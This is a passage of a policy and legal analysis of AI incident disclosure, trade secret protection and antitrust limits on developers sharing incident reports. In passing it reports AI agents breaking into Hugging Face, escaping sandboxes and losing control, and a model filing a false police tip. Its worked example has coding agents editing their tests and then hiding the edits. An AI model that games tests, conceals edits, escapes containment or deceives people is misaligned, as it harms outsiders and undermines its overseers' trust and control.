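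The FTC can compare what the companies promised with what happened by asking for marketing materials alongside incident records. It would have less to compare if a developer had made no claims about safety. AI companies would therefore get some legal benefit from following the airline custom of not advertising safety, even if it didn't lead them to share reports.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

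In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, in a wider account of unintended actions by its models. Fortune reported that the Philadelphia police then called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police had lost almost nothing and complained mainly about the two-month delay. They were criticising Anthropic's monitoring if it took most of that time to notice the tip, or its decision to stay silent if it noticed quickly and then waited. These failings deserve different responses. A developer that wants to avoid being accused of staying silent can report when it detected an event separately from when the event happened.

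A better-known rival might never have mentioned a tip that a spam filter had already caught, and so would have received no criticism. For small incidents like this one, disclosure can plausibly harm the developer more than the incident itself. Here disclosure led to an angry quotation in the press, but the damage would probably have been worse if the police had traced the tip to Anthropic on their own.

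### What Cruise lost by leaving something out

Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors (GM), is an example of what a developer can lose when it gives regulators an incomplete account. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

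Cruise's staff met regulators the day after the crash. They tried to play a video of it, but a poor internet connection interrupted playback, and they did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before that day's meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that staff intended to mislead them.

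| Date | Consequence | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits | The cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars | The cars could move after a crash when they should stay still |
| Mid-2024 | The state's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
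| September 2024 | The federal road safety agency imposed a $1.5m penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |
| December 2024 | GM stopped funding the robotaxi business | Cost, time and growing competition |

Cruise's three fines for incomplete or false reporting totaled about $2.1m. GM had invested more than $10bn in the company, so the fines were negligible compared with the loss of the permits. Cruise suspended its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff.

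The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 11 days after it obtained the full video, both because Cruise had left something out and because the video showed that its software could drag a person along a street. A completely candid company might also have lost its permits, though perhaps for a shorter time. The omission clearly made Cruise's position worse, since regulators had to decide whether to believe the company's next safety report, but the case does not show that the omission alone ended the business. GM closed the programme more than a year later, when Waymo, a competitor that had kept its permits, was expanding.

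Florida bases its suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a similar accusation. According to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, the state claims that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and concealed serious risks of ChatGPT while marketing it aggressively.

### Whether candour attracts scrutiny

Arnold and Llerena write that, while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. They offer no data, but the claim is plausible. The California complaint is the best support for it, because the state quotes OpenAI's own reports against the company and could not do the same to a rival that had published none.

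The federal investigation is weaker evidence than it first appears that disclosing an incident brings regulatory scrutiny. Anthropic published its account of unintended actions on 9 October, and the FTC sent its document demands five days later. But Anthropic's report cannot have started the investigation, because Bot Mutiny had reported on 5 October that the agency had already confirmed it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. OpenAI's July announcement could have contributed, but Hugging Face had already disclosed publicly that an AI agent had broken into its systems, so OpenAI was choosing between naming itself and waiting for someone else to name it.

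Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that companies lose more market value when somebody else reveals the problem. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that companies had disclosed with attacks they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and 3.6 per cent for the withheld ones. Much of that gap may arise because companies seem to withhold the most serious attacks, which would have lowered share values more even if the companies had disclosed them.

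The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. Malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but the results are evidence against the idea that admitting errors leads to a surge in lawsuits. However, the health system was speaking directly to injured patients and offering them money. An AI developer that publishes a report for everyone gets less goodwill from any one reader.

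Concealment can also expose individuals to prosecution. Uber paid hackers to keep quiet about a 2016 breach that affected 57 million people, and a jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. Uber itself paid $148m to settle with the American states, largely as a penalty for hiding the breach. That was far more than regulators fined Cruise.

All of these concealments came to light, and that limits what they can show about a company deciding whether to stay silent. Let F be what a failure costs when the company discloses it, C the extra cost if others discover that the company hid it, and h the probability that they do. Disclosure costs F, and silence costs h(F + C) on average. Silence is therefore cheaper when

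h < F / (F + C).

If a public failure costs a company $50m (F), as in the earlier example of a leak, and being caught concealing it adds $200m (C), a company that considers only money should stay silent when the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. Cruise had almost no chance of keeping its secret, because there was an injured pedestrian, a video and several agencies asking questions. In the Philadelphia case, secrecy was also difficult because the police had the tip on file.

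A near miss inside a developer's own test environment leaves no victim and no outside record. If the chance of discovery is only 2 per cent, C, the cost of being caught concealing the incident, would have to reach $2.45bn before disclosure became cheaper. Heavier fines are therefore unlikely to persuade developers to disclose, but subpoenas might. California learned of more than 80 losses of control only after it began questioning OpenAI, and most of them had never been made public.

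## Whether sharing an incident forfeits trade secret protection

A developer that shares an incident report in confidence normally keeps its trade secrets if it has a suitable agreement with the recipients and follows it. Publishing the report ends protection for everything in it. Recipients also take a legal risk, because the developer may later accuse them of using the report in unauthorized ways.

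### The legal test

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in US federal courts over the misuse of their trade secrets. Under the definition in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, almost any technical or business information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and that secrecy gives it actual or potential economic value. The information must also not be generally known to people who could profit from it, or easy for them to discover by lawful means.

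Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful ways to learn a trade secret. A developer would therefore struggle to claim trade secret protection for a weakness that any customer could find by prompting a released model. It would have a stronger claim for what it learned from an internal model.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets nearly the same conditions. Information counts as secret only if it is not generally known among people who normally deal with that kind of information. Few people train frontier models, so a method that every leading developer has worked out for itself could fail this test even if the public has never heard of it.

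A company also has to say exactly what its secret is. Wilson Sonsini's *Federal Circuit Reminds Plaintiffs to Specify Their Trade Secrets* describes a dispute between the hair care companies Olaplex and L'Oréal in which an appeals court stressed that vague categories of information are not enough. A developer that claimed everything in its incident report as a trade secret would probably lose.

### Which parts of a report qualify

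The design of a reward signal is a strong candidate for trade secret protection. *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, from Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specialises in trade secrets, includes the view that proprietary training methods comfortably meet the test. The protection covers the particular design, not the general idea. Every developer knows to penalise a model for cheating, but only one may know which penalty worked and how large it had to be.

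A private evaluation set, the tasks a developer uses to test its models, also qualifies as a trade secret fairly easily. It costs money to build and loses much of its value if models train on the answers. But OpenAI could not claim protection for the ExploitGym prompts from the Hugging Face incident, because they were already public.

A detection method qualifies as a trade secret if it goes beyond standard practice. A monitor that reliably catches AI agents tampering with their own logs would qualify, because a rival could save months of work by copying it. An ordinary alert about unusual account activity is common knowledge among security staff, so it would not qualify.

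A failed training run is the least obvious candidate for trade secret protection, because the company is claiming to own a mistake. Knowledge of the failure is valuable to the extent that a rival is likely to repeat it. If a rival has a one in four chance of repeating a run that would cost it $30m, the warning is worth about $7.5m to it. The federal definition of a trade secret does not mention failures, but it covers all types of technical information, and the information's value can be actual or potential. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, expressly includes the results of costly research that proves a process will not work. In *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek* (1986), a federal appeals court observed that knowing what not to do often leads to knowing what to do.

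The mere fact that an incident happened is harder to protect as a trade secret. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that a company's safety processes could be trade secrets, while their results, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be. Hiding an embarrassing failure may save a developer money, but the embarrassment itself doesn't help a rival build anything.

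Some developers claim safety work as a trade secret. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, listed "proprietary safety tuning protocols" among the secrets it accused OpenAI of taking, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. No court ruled on whether those protocols qualified as trade secrets, because the case failed for other reasons.

### How protection depends on the recipient

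In the simplest case, a developer publishes an account of the incident and loses protection only for what it discloses. When OpenAI disclosed that it had rewarded an agent for copying a software library, it gave up any right to stop rivals from using that information to avoid the same mistake. It kept whatever rights it had in the details it withheld, such as the training stages on its graph. Earlier publications can also defeat a trade secret claim. Faegre Drinker's *Multimillion-Dollar Trade Secret Verdict Reversed by Federal Circuit Due to Prior Disclosure* (2026) describes a company that lost its verdict partly because earlier patents had disclosed the concepts it claimed. A developer should therefore check its own research papers before marking a report as secret.

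Telling a few other companies in confidence does not necessarily forfeit protection, because the law requires reasonable measures to keep the information secret, not total silence. In the *Fourtek* case, the plaintiff had described its furnace modifications to two companies it did business with. The court decided that it could still have a trade secret because it had told only those two, and did so to further its own economic interests. A developer that warns a rival in the hope of receiving warnings in return could make a similar argument.

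A trade secret can still lose protection through carelessness. In the Federal Circuit case *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a small company called Convolve had a way of making disk drives both fast and quiet. It signed confidentiality agreements with the computer maker Compaq and the drive maker Seagate. Seagate's agreement protected written material marked as confidential. It protected a spoken or visual presentation only if Convolve called it confidential at the time and then confirmed this in writing within 20 days, describing the specific information.

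The companies first met in October 1998 and afterward confirmed in writing that the agreements covered the meeting. Convolve gave two more presentations in 1999 but never sent a confirmation for either. It sent Seagate copies of the slides from one and a letter about the other, but did not state in either that the information was confidential. The court ruled that this information had lost any trade secret status it might have had.

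Convolve argued that everyone had understood the talks to be confidential, and a Seagate employee testified that he had thought so. The court rejected this argument because it conflicted with the written agreement. It also refused to find an unwritten duty of confidence, because a written agreement replaces any implied one on the same subject. The decision does not bind later courts, but it suggests that a developer who signs a confidentiality agreement and does not follow it properly may have less protection than the general law would have given with no agreement at all.

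Safety staff are especially likely to make Convolve's mistake. An engineer who sees agents attacking a rival's systems should phone the rival at once, and may then forget to confirm in writing that the call was confidential. An agreement that automatically covers calls between named people would avoid the problem, but the companies have to sign it before the emergency.

An agreement can also stop covering new disclosures. Convolve's agreements covered only disclosures made before certain dates in 2000, so they would not have covered a later conversation. The duty to keep the information secret can end too. If a company lets recipients share the information freely after three years, it can hardly argue after that point that it is still taking reasonable measures to protect it.

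A large membership makes a leak more likely, even though the law sets no maximum number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

where n is the number of recipients. That is about 10 per cent for five companies and 45 per cent for 30. A court might also ask whether a fact that every serious competitor knows still has value as a secret. The owner could answer that its partners learned the fact in confidence and that companies outside the group would still pay for it. Felstead notes that the Frontier Model Forum has published very few details of how its members share information, so outsiders can't tell how well its agreement handles these risks.

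A later section covers the confidentiality of reports that companies file with governments, but employees can also go to the authorities themselves. Section 1833 of the federal law, which appears in WIPO Lex's *United States Code, Title 18, Part I, Chapter 90* (2016), protects an individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It also covers court documents that the individual files under seal. Wilson and colleagues point out that it does not cover disclosure to a competitor, a journalist or the public.

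They also point out that many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. An employee who told an official about a lawful but alarming near miss could therefore fall outside the immunity. California's Senate Bill 53 has since narrowed this gap. Frontier developers must now report critical safety incidents to the state, so an employee who tells an official that their employer may have hidden one is reporting a suspected violation. The EU's exception is broader because it can protect someone who reveals misconduct in the public interest, even if the conduct was legal and the person did not go to an official.

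### The recipient's risk

The recipient of an incident report may face more legal risk than the sender, although discussions of incident sharing usually focus on what the sender could lose. Under federal law, a company misappropriates a trade secret if it uses the secret without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it had a duty to limit that use. A confidential report comes with such a duty. If the sharing agreement allows use "for safety purposes only", a recipient that uses the report to build a more reliable product may have breached the agreement.

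Suppose company B has been trying since January to stop its agents from cheating on coding tests. In March it receives a report from company A about the same problem, and in May it releases a model that no longer cheats. B may have found the fix independently, which is legal, but A may suspect from the timing that B used its report.

Courts can treat unusually fast development as evidence that a company used another's trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes the 2019 case of WeRide, a self-driving car company whose former chief executive allegedly copied its code and founded a competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former WeRide employee's last day. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction.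 Sharing safety information is supposed to help companies fix problems unusually quickly, so a company that does so after receiving a warning may create the same kind of evidence against itself.

A company that loses such a case can owe the owner's losses plus any profit it made from the secret. If it acted wilfully and maliciously, a court can add up to twice that amount. A company that deliberately misused a secret worth $20m could therefore owe $60m, before legal fees. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misuse.

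The sender and recipient can reduce this risk by defining the permitted use broadly. For example, the agreement could let the recipient apply the report's lesson to any of its models and prohibit it only from publishing the report or passing it on.

Another approach is for a small team at B to read the report and tell the engineers only what to check, so that B can show that the people who built its model never saw A's details. This works well for a lesson such as "isolate the agents' networks" but badly for a reward failure, because the engineers who design rewards need the details.

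People can't return what they remember, though. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in western US states, explains that information an employee has memorised can still be a trade secret, and treats the employee's personal skills separately. Commercial agreements sometimes include a residuals clause, which lets staff use ideas they remember but didn't memorise on purpose. The clause protects a recipient well, but the main lesson of an incident often fits in one sentence that any engineer would remember. A sender that accepts the clause should assume it has given the lesson away and can protect only the code, figures and documents.

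### Lawsuits between AI developers

A company has some reason to worry that reading a rival's incident report could expose it to a trade secret suit. Beck Reed Riden reports that American companies filed 1,552 trade secret cases in federal courts in 2025, about 20 per cent more than the year before. Lawyers told Law360 (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*) that AI companies are turning to these suits because other intellectual property laws give them little protection.

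xAI's suit against OpenAI is the case closest to an incident exchange. xAI alleged that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, described xAI's reinforcement learning methods during a job presentation at OpenAI, using a slide marked "confidential". Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time in June 2026. She found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew it was hearing xAI's secrets. Even if OpenAI had heard them, passively receiving a secret is not enough for liability. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her concern that a different ruling could expose employers "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

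This ruling offers limited reassurance to members of an incident exchange. OpenAI won because xAI could not show knowledge or use on OpenAI's part. A company that requests a report under a confidentiality agreement knows that the contents are confidential and intends to use them. If sued, it would have to argue that the agreement allowed what it did, so the wording on permitted use matters far more than in a hiring dispute.

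Apple's suit against OpenAI shows how much an accused company may have to do before a court rules on the accusation. Apple alleges that former employees took hardware secrets to OpenAI, which denies it. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination. Apple had also asked to inspect every device and file store that held its secrets. The judge called this a "huge ask", according to *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (Claims Journal, 2026), and Apple's lawyer offered to limit the search to a few people.

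OpenAI then accused Apple of the same thing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) describes counterclaims alleging that an engineer spent six months at OpenAI, took confidential plans and returned to Apple. Apple denies using him to get the plans. The two companies are also partners, and ChatGPT has been part of Apple's software for two years. A developer that receives incident reports could face a similar dispute with a partner it depends on.

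Both disputes began with employees changing jobs, and neither involved a report that one company willingly gave another. They are evidence that AI developers will sue each other over secrets, but only weak evidence that they would sue over information shared in a safety exchange. A company that sued another member of the exchange for learning from its warning would probably stop receiving warnings from the other members.

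### Sharing a reward failure with five rivals

Suppose developer A trained coding agents by rewarding them whenever a program passed its tests, and the agents learned to edit the tests. When A penalized editing, the agents learned to hide their edits. A finally solved the problem by moving the tests to a computer the agents could not reach. A now wants to warn five rivals without losing its trade secrets.

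The failed penalty is negative know-how and perhaps the most valuable part of the report, since many engineers would try it first. A therefore writes two documents. A one-page summary describes the events above, including the failed penalty. An annex contains the reward formula, example tasks and a graph of how often agents cheated over the course of training.

| Step | What A does | Why |
|---|---|---|
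| Scope | Lists both documents in the agreement and names each secret in the annex | Courts reject vague claims |
| Permitted use | Lets recipients use the summary in any model, and the annex only to find and repair this flaw | Reduces disputes over repairs that also improve a product |
| Calls and meetings | Covers them automatically, and still sends a written list within 20 days | Avoids Convolve's mistake |
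| Duration | Makes the duty last until the information becomes public | A fixed term would eventually free recipients to talk |
| Readers | Limits the annex to named staff and bans passing it on | Shows reasonable measures |
| Earlier work | Asks each recipient to store a dated record of its own related research before opening the annex | Helps an honest recipient prove independent discovery |
| Markings | Marks every page and file as confidential, and words each company's copy slightly differently | Gives clear notice and helps to trace a leak |
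| Edits | Removes the model's name, the computing budget and the exact size of the penalty | A leak can't reveal what A never sent |

The agreement should also exclude information that a recipient already had, developed independently or received lawfully from someone else. Convolve's agreements had similar exclusions. Without these protections for the recipient, a careful legal department would probably refuse to let anyone open the annex.

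If an engineer at one of the five companies posts the annex online, A can sue that company for breaking the agreement and may be able to sue for misappropriation. An individual who steals a trade secret for financial gain can face up to ten years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. But once the annex is widely known, A can no longer stop outsiders from using it. The four companies that kept to the agreement can use it too, if the agreement has the usual exclusion for public information. A is left with trade secret protection only for what it edited out of the annex, and with its claim for damages against the leaker.

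A private leak does less legal harm. If the engineer sends the annex to a sixth company, the information is still not generally known. That company is liable if it uses the annex while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from someone who owed A a duty of secrecy. The markings make it hard for the company to claim ignorance. But A has to find out about the leak first, and it may leave no trace.

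### Whether anyone could prove misuse

US and European law allow a developer to share most incident reports in confidence without giving up its trade secrets. If a company refuses to share for fear of losing them, a competent lawyer could usually solve the problem with a confidentiality agreement. On this view, the main obstacles to sharing are trust and the enforcement of such agreements.

But trade secret rights are of little use if nobody can enforce them, and they are unusually hard to enforce in AI training. Beck Reed Riden explains that even the people who build a frontier model can't fully trace how particular information shaped its abilities. An outsider would need the rival's training records, which it normally gets only after a court has let the case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI asked for six months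 to look for evidence after its first dismissal, and that Judge Lin refused because xAI should have investigated before suing.

Misuse of negative know-how is even harder to prove. If a rival copies A's reward formula, its files may contain the formula, but if it skips the penalty that failed for A, the only evidence is that it never ran that experiment. A could not use WeRide's argument about speed either, because a rival can reach the right repair quickly through luck or good judgement. Once a competitor has read A's information, A is therefore least able to protect the part that is most useful for preventing another incident.

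This objection is convincing about quiet use, but it applies less well to leaks. A published annex is visible, and if each recipient was given a slightly different copy, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. A developer can accept this limit by sharing only lessons it is willing to let rivals use and relying on the law to keep those lessons from spreading further. Contracts can't make a developer willing to share a reward design that it wants no competitor to use.

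The difficulty of proving misuse should also reassure recipients worried about unfounded accusations, though defending against one would still be expensive. OpenAI has asked xAI to pay $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, which it says is only part of what it spent on a case that never got past the opening stage.

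## When antitrust law allows competitors to exchange incident information

A confidentiality agreement protects a developer's secrets from outsiders, but private exchanges between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. Under current American law, frontier developers can probably exchange technical accounts of their failures. Exchanging launch plans is much riskier, and an agreement to hold back a model could be illegal no matter how good the reason. Most of the political debate in 2026 has been about delaying models, but it also affects incident reports because the main bill in Congress would permit competitors both to agree on delays and to share reports.

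### Two tests under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The plaintiff also has to prove an agreement, so a developer that decides alone to publish its failures or delay a model does not violate section 1, even if its rivals later do the same.

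Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually per se illegal, which means courts condemn them without asking about motives or effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing innovation. The defendants can then show that the agreement also benefited competition, for instance by leading to a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

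Plaintiffs usually lose under the rule of reason, often at the first step. But there are many potential plaintiffs because, as Felstead explains, federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss, so an overcharge of $100m costs the defendants $300m.

### What makes an exchange of information dangerous

*United States v. Container Corporation* (1969) concerned makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States. When a competitor asked, each company would share the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and it expected the same in return. The Supreme Court found an antitrust violation even though the companies had not agreed what to charge. The 18 firms supplied about 90 per cent of the boxes in the region, their boxes were much alike, and sellers who knew a rival's price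 mostly matched it.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court made clear that exchanges of information among competitors are not per se illegal. Plasterboard manufacturers had phoned each other to check whether a customer was telling the truth about a rival's lower offer. The Court accepted that exchanging even price information can sometimes make a market more competitive, and told judges to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

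In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), fourteen oil companies had exchanged detailed data on what they paid their professional staff, and an employee alleged that this kept salaries down. The court let her case proceed. The opinion, written by Sonia Sotomayor, then an appeals court judge, lists factors that make an exchange more likely to harm competition: the information is current or concerns the future, it is specific rather than averaged, the public can't see it, and the competitors meet to discuss it. These factors matter more in a market with few companies.

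Frontier AI is such a market, so developers cannot rely on a small market share to keep an exchange lawful and have to rely on the content of the information instead.

| | Technical incident report | Report with a release date | Agreement to delay a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Our agents escaped through a shared service" | "So we are moving our launch from March to June" | "None of us will launch until we have all fixed this" |
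| Period concerned | The past | The future | The future |
| Main harm to competition | Developers may become more alike | Rivals can relax or adjust their own launches | Customers wait longer for better products |
| Main benefit | Safer and more reliable products | None that the safety lesson requires | Time to repair a danger |
| Likely test | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Rule of reason, with real risk | Possibly per se illegal |

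A technical incident report has little to do with prices and mostly describes past events. It also produces the kind of benefit that courts recognise, because a recipient that avoids the same failure can sell a better product. A plaintiff could argue that sharing gives companies less reason to try to be safer than their rivals, who will learn the same lessons. That harm is real, but it would be hard to prove that it outweighed the benefit of avoiding accidents.

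The release date in the middle column raises an antitrust concern because rivals that learn of a delay until June no longer have to hurry their own products out in March. Sharing the date could have much the same effect as an agreement to delay, even though nobody has promised anything. Recipients don't need the date to check their own sandboxes, so the sender should delete it. Felstead lists projected release dates among the information that can weaken competition, and adds that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model might infer market-sensitive facts from it. A detailed account of what an internal model did could reveal similar facts.

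In August, OpenAI publicly disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It needed nobody's agreement to do this, and the information was available to customers and small competitors as well as large ones. Sharing the same information privately among the four or five leading developers would look much more suspicious under antitrust law. Antitrust law therefore tends to favour publication, whereas trade secret law favours confidentiality, and a company sharing an incident report has to satisfy both.

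### Agreements to pause

Felstead examines Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause similar work if one developer's model fails. There is little legal risk if each developer decides independently to pause, perhaps under public pressure, because there is no agreement between them. But if they sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as an ordinary restriction of output and condemn it per se.

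Competing companies could instead each sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor. Felstead thinks this might help them argue for the rule of reason, particularly if the tests left the auditor no discretion, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. If a law required the pause, obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

Courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to output restrictions that an industry needs in order to function. Sports leagues are the usual example, because teams have to agree on a schedule before they can sell any games. AI developers can release models without one another's consent, so the comparison gives them limited help.

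### An agreement not to compete on safety

It would be legally dangerous for AI companies to sign a written version of the airline norm, even though the idea sounds attractive. "We will not compete on safety" could mean that no company will boast about being safer, or that no company will try to be safer.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over equipment to control air pollution. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed to develop this equipment on a non-competitive basis, to install it only on dates they all accepted, and not to seek publicity for solving the problem ahead of the others. According to the complaint, the arrangement kept devices from reaching customers sooner. The companies settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from agreeing on installation dates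 and from exchanging confidential information about their development of the equipment.

That last restriction suggests that technical exchanges can carry antitrust risk, even when companies defend them, as the carmakers did, as a way to solve a public problem faster. But the settlement limited sharing to remedy an alleged agreement to hold technology back, so it is weak authority against companies that share a lesson and leave each other free to act on it.

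The European Union reached a similar result half a century later. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement, and a single meeting where competitors exchange sensitive plans can qualify as one. Companies can defend a restriction if it produces benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

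In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875m under this article. Engineers from the two groups and Daimler had met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The Commission found that they had agreed on the size of the tanks and had reassured each other that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required, though the technology allowed it. The case did not involve price fixing. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

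The Commission also told the carmakers that it had no concerns about them standardising the filler neck for the fluid, discussing the fluid's quality standards or jointly developing dosing software. By analogy, AI developers could agree on a common format for incident reports or a shared test for sandbox escapes, but not on how much monitoring is enough. An American exemption would not change this for a developer that sells in Europe.

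Companies accused of such an agreement would reply that they were protecting the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's ethical code forbade members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

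Developers that exchange incident reports can argue that better information improves their products, which benefits competition, so they don't need the defence that failed for the engineers. The ruling is a much bigger obstacle to a joint delay, because developers would have to argue that competition itself is making companies careless.

An agreement among developers that restricts only advertising might survive an antitrust challenge. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court required a fuller examination of the limits a dentists' association had placed on advertising about price and quality, because patients can't easily check such claims and the limits might have prevented deception. Developers could make the same argument about claims that one model is safer than another. But they would still be agreeing to withhold information that some customers want, and a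 plaintiff would ask why they didn't ban only false claims.

### From the cybersecurity statement to a gap in guidance

Companies had similar antitrust fears about exchanging information on computer attacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies reasoned that technical information about a threat, such as the signature of a malicious program, is very different from a company's prices or plans. The same reasoning applies to most of what a technical incident report contains.

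According to Just Security, companies were still worried after the statement, partly because it could not bind private plaintiffs. Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" or help each other against a threat. Just Security argues that the act made the law much more certain, though it may not have changed much about what was legal.

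Just Security also writes that the 2015 Act does not cover the new risks from AI. That is true of many of them, but some parts of an AI incident look like ordinary cybersecurity information. In the Hugging Face case, the Act would probably cover information about the flaws in the package service and the stolen credentials, but it would not cover information about the reward that taught agents to get around broken tasks.

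The Act's protection is also no longer dependable. The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and has since relied on short extensions, one of which ran to the end of September 2026. A company that wants to use the exemption first has to check whether it is still in force.

There is now less general guidance as well. In 2000 the agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements they would not normally challenge. One zone covered collaborators with no more than 20 per cent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. With six comparable developers, three could have worked together under the second zone, but an exchange among all six would not have qualified. Felstead thinks the old zones would have been of little use to frontier developers.

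The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, and one other commissioner voted against withdrawing them. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a new version, and RAND and the Law Reform Institute, among others, urged them to address AI security.

For *The Prompt* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed antitrust specialists, who mostly wanted safe harbours restored and clearer rules on information sharing. One asked for the return of a 1996 health care policy that had protected surveys of prices and costs if a third party ran them, the data were at least three months old, and enough companies took part to hide each one's figures. Lawyers in other industries relied on it for decades. An exchange for AI incidents could copy this design, but if only five developers took part, each would be much easier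 to identify than one hospital among fifty.

### Too cautious to discuss distillation

According to Just Security, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified to Congress that antitrust concerns had led the Forum's members to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

The relevant facts include suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of prompts, and each company sees only its own share of them. Exchanging these facts seems about as legally safe as exchanging the address of a hacker's server. Discussing how to counter distillation is riskier, because the obvious measures include refusing certain customers and limiting the release of a model. A joint refusal to sell to a customer could be an illegal boycott. The members' caution about discussing countermeasures was reasonable,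 but their caution about exchanging facts suggests that lawyers were having them avoid even conduct that was probably legal.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026 to remove this uncertainty. The bill would create two exemptions, allowing companies to exchange information or assistance about a covered AI security risk and to agree to delay or limit a model to reduce such a risk.

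The bill defines six covered risks:

- a hostile state (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure with a significant effect on security or public health
- AI substantially reduces the ability of people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down
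- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the above
- outsiders could gain unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile state.

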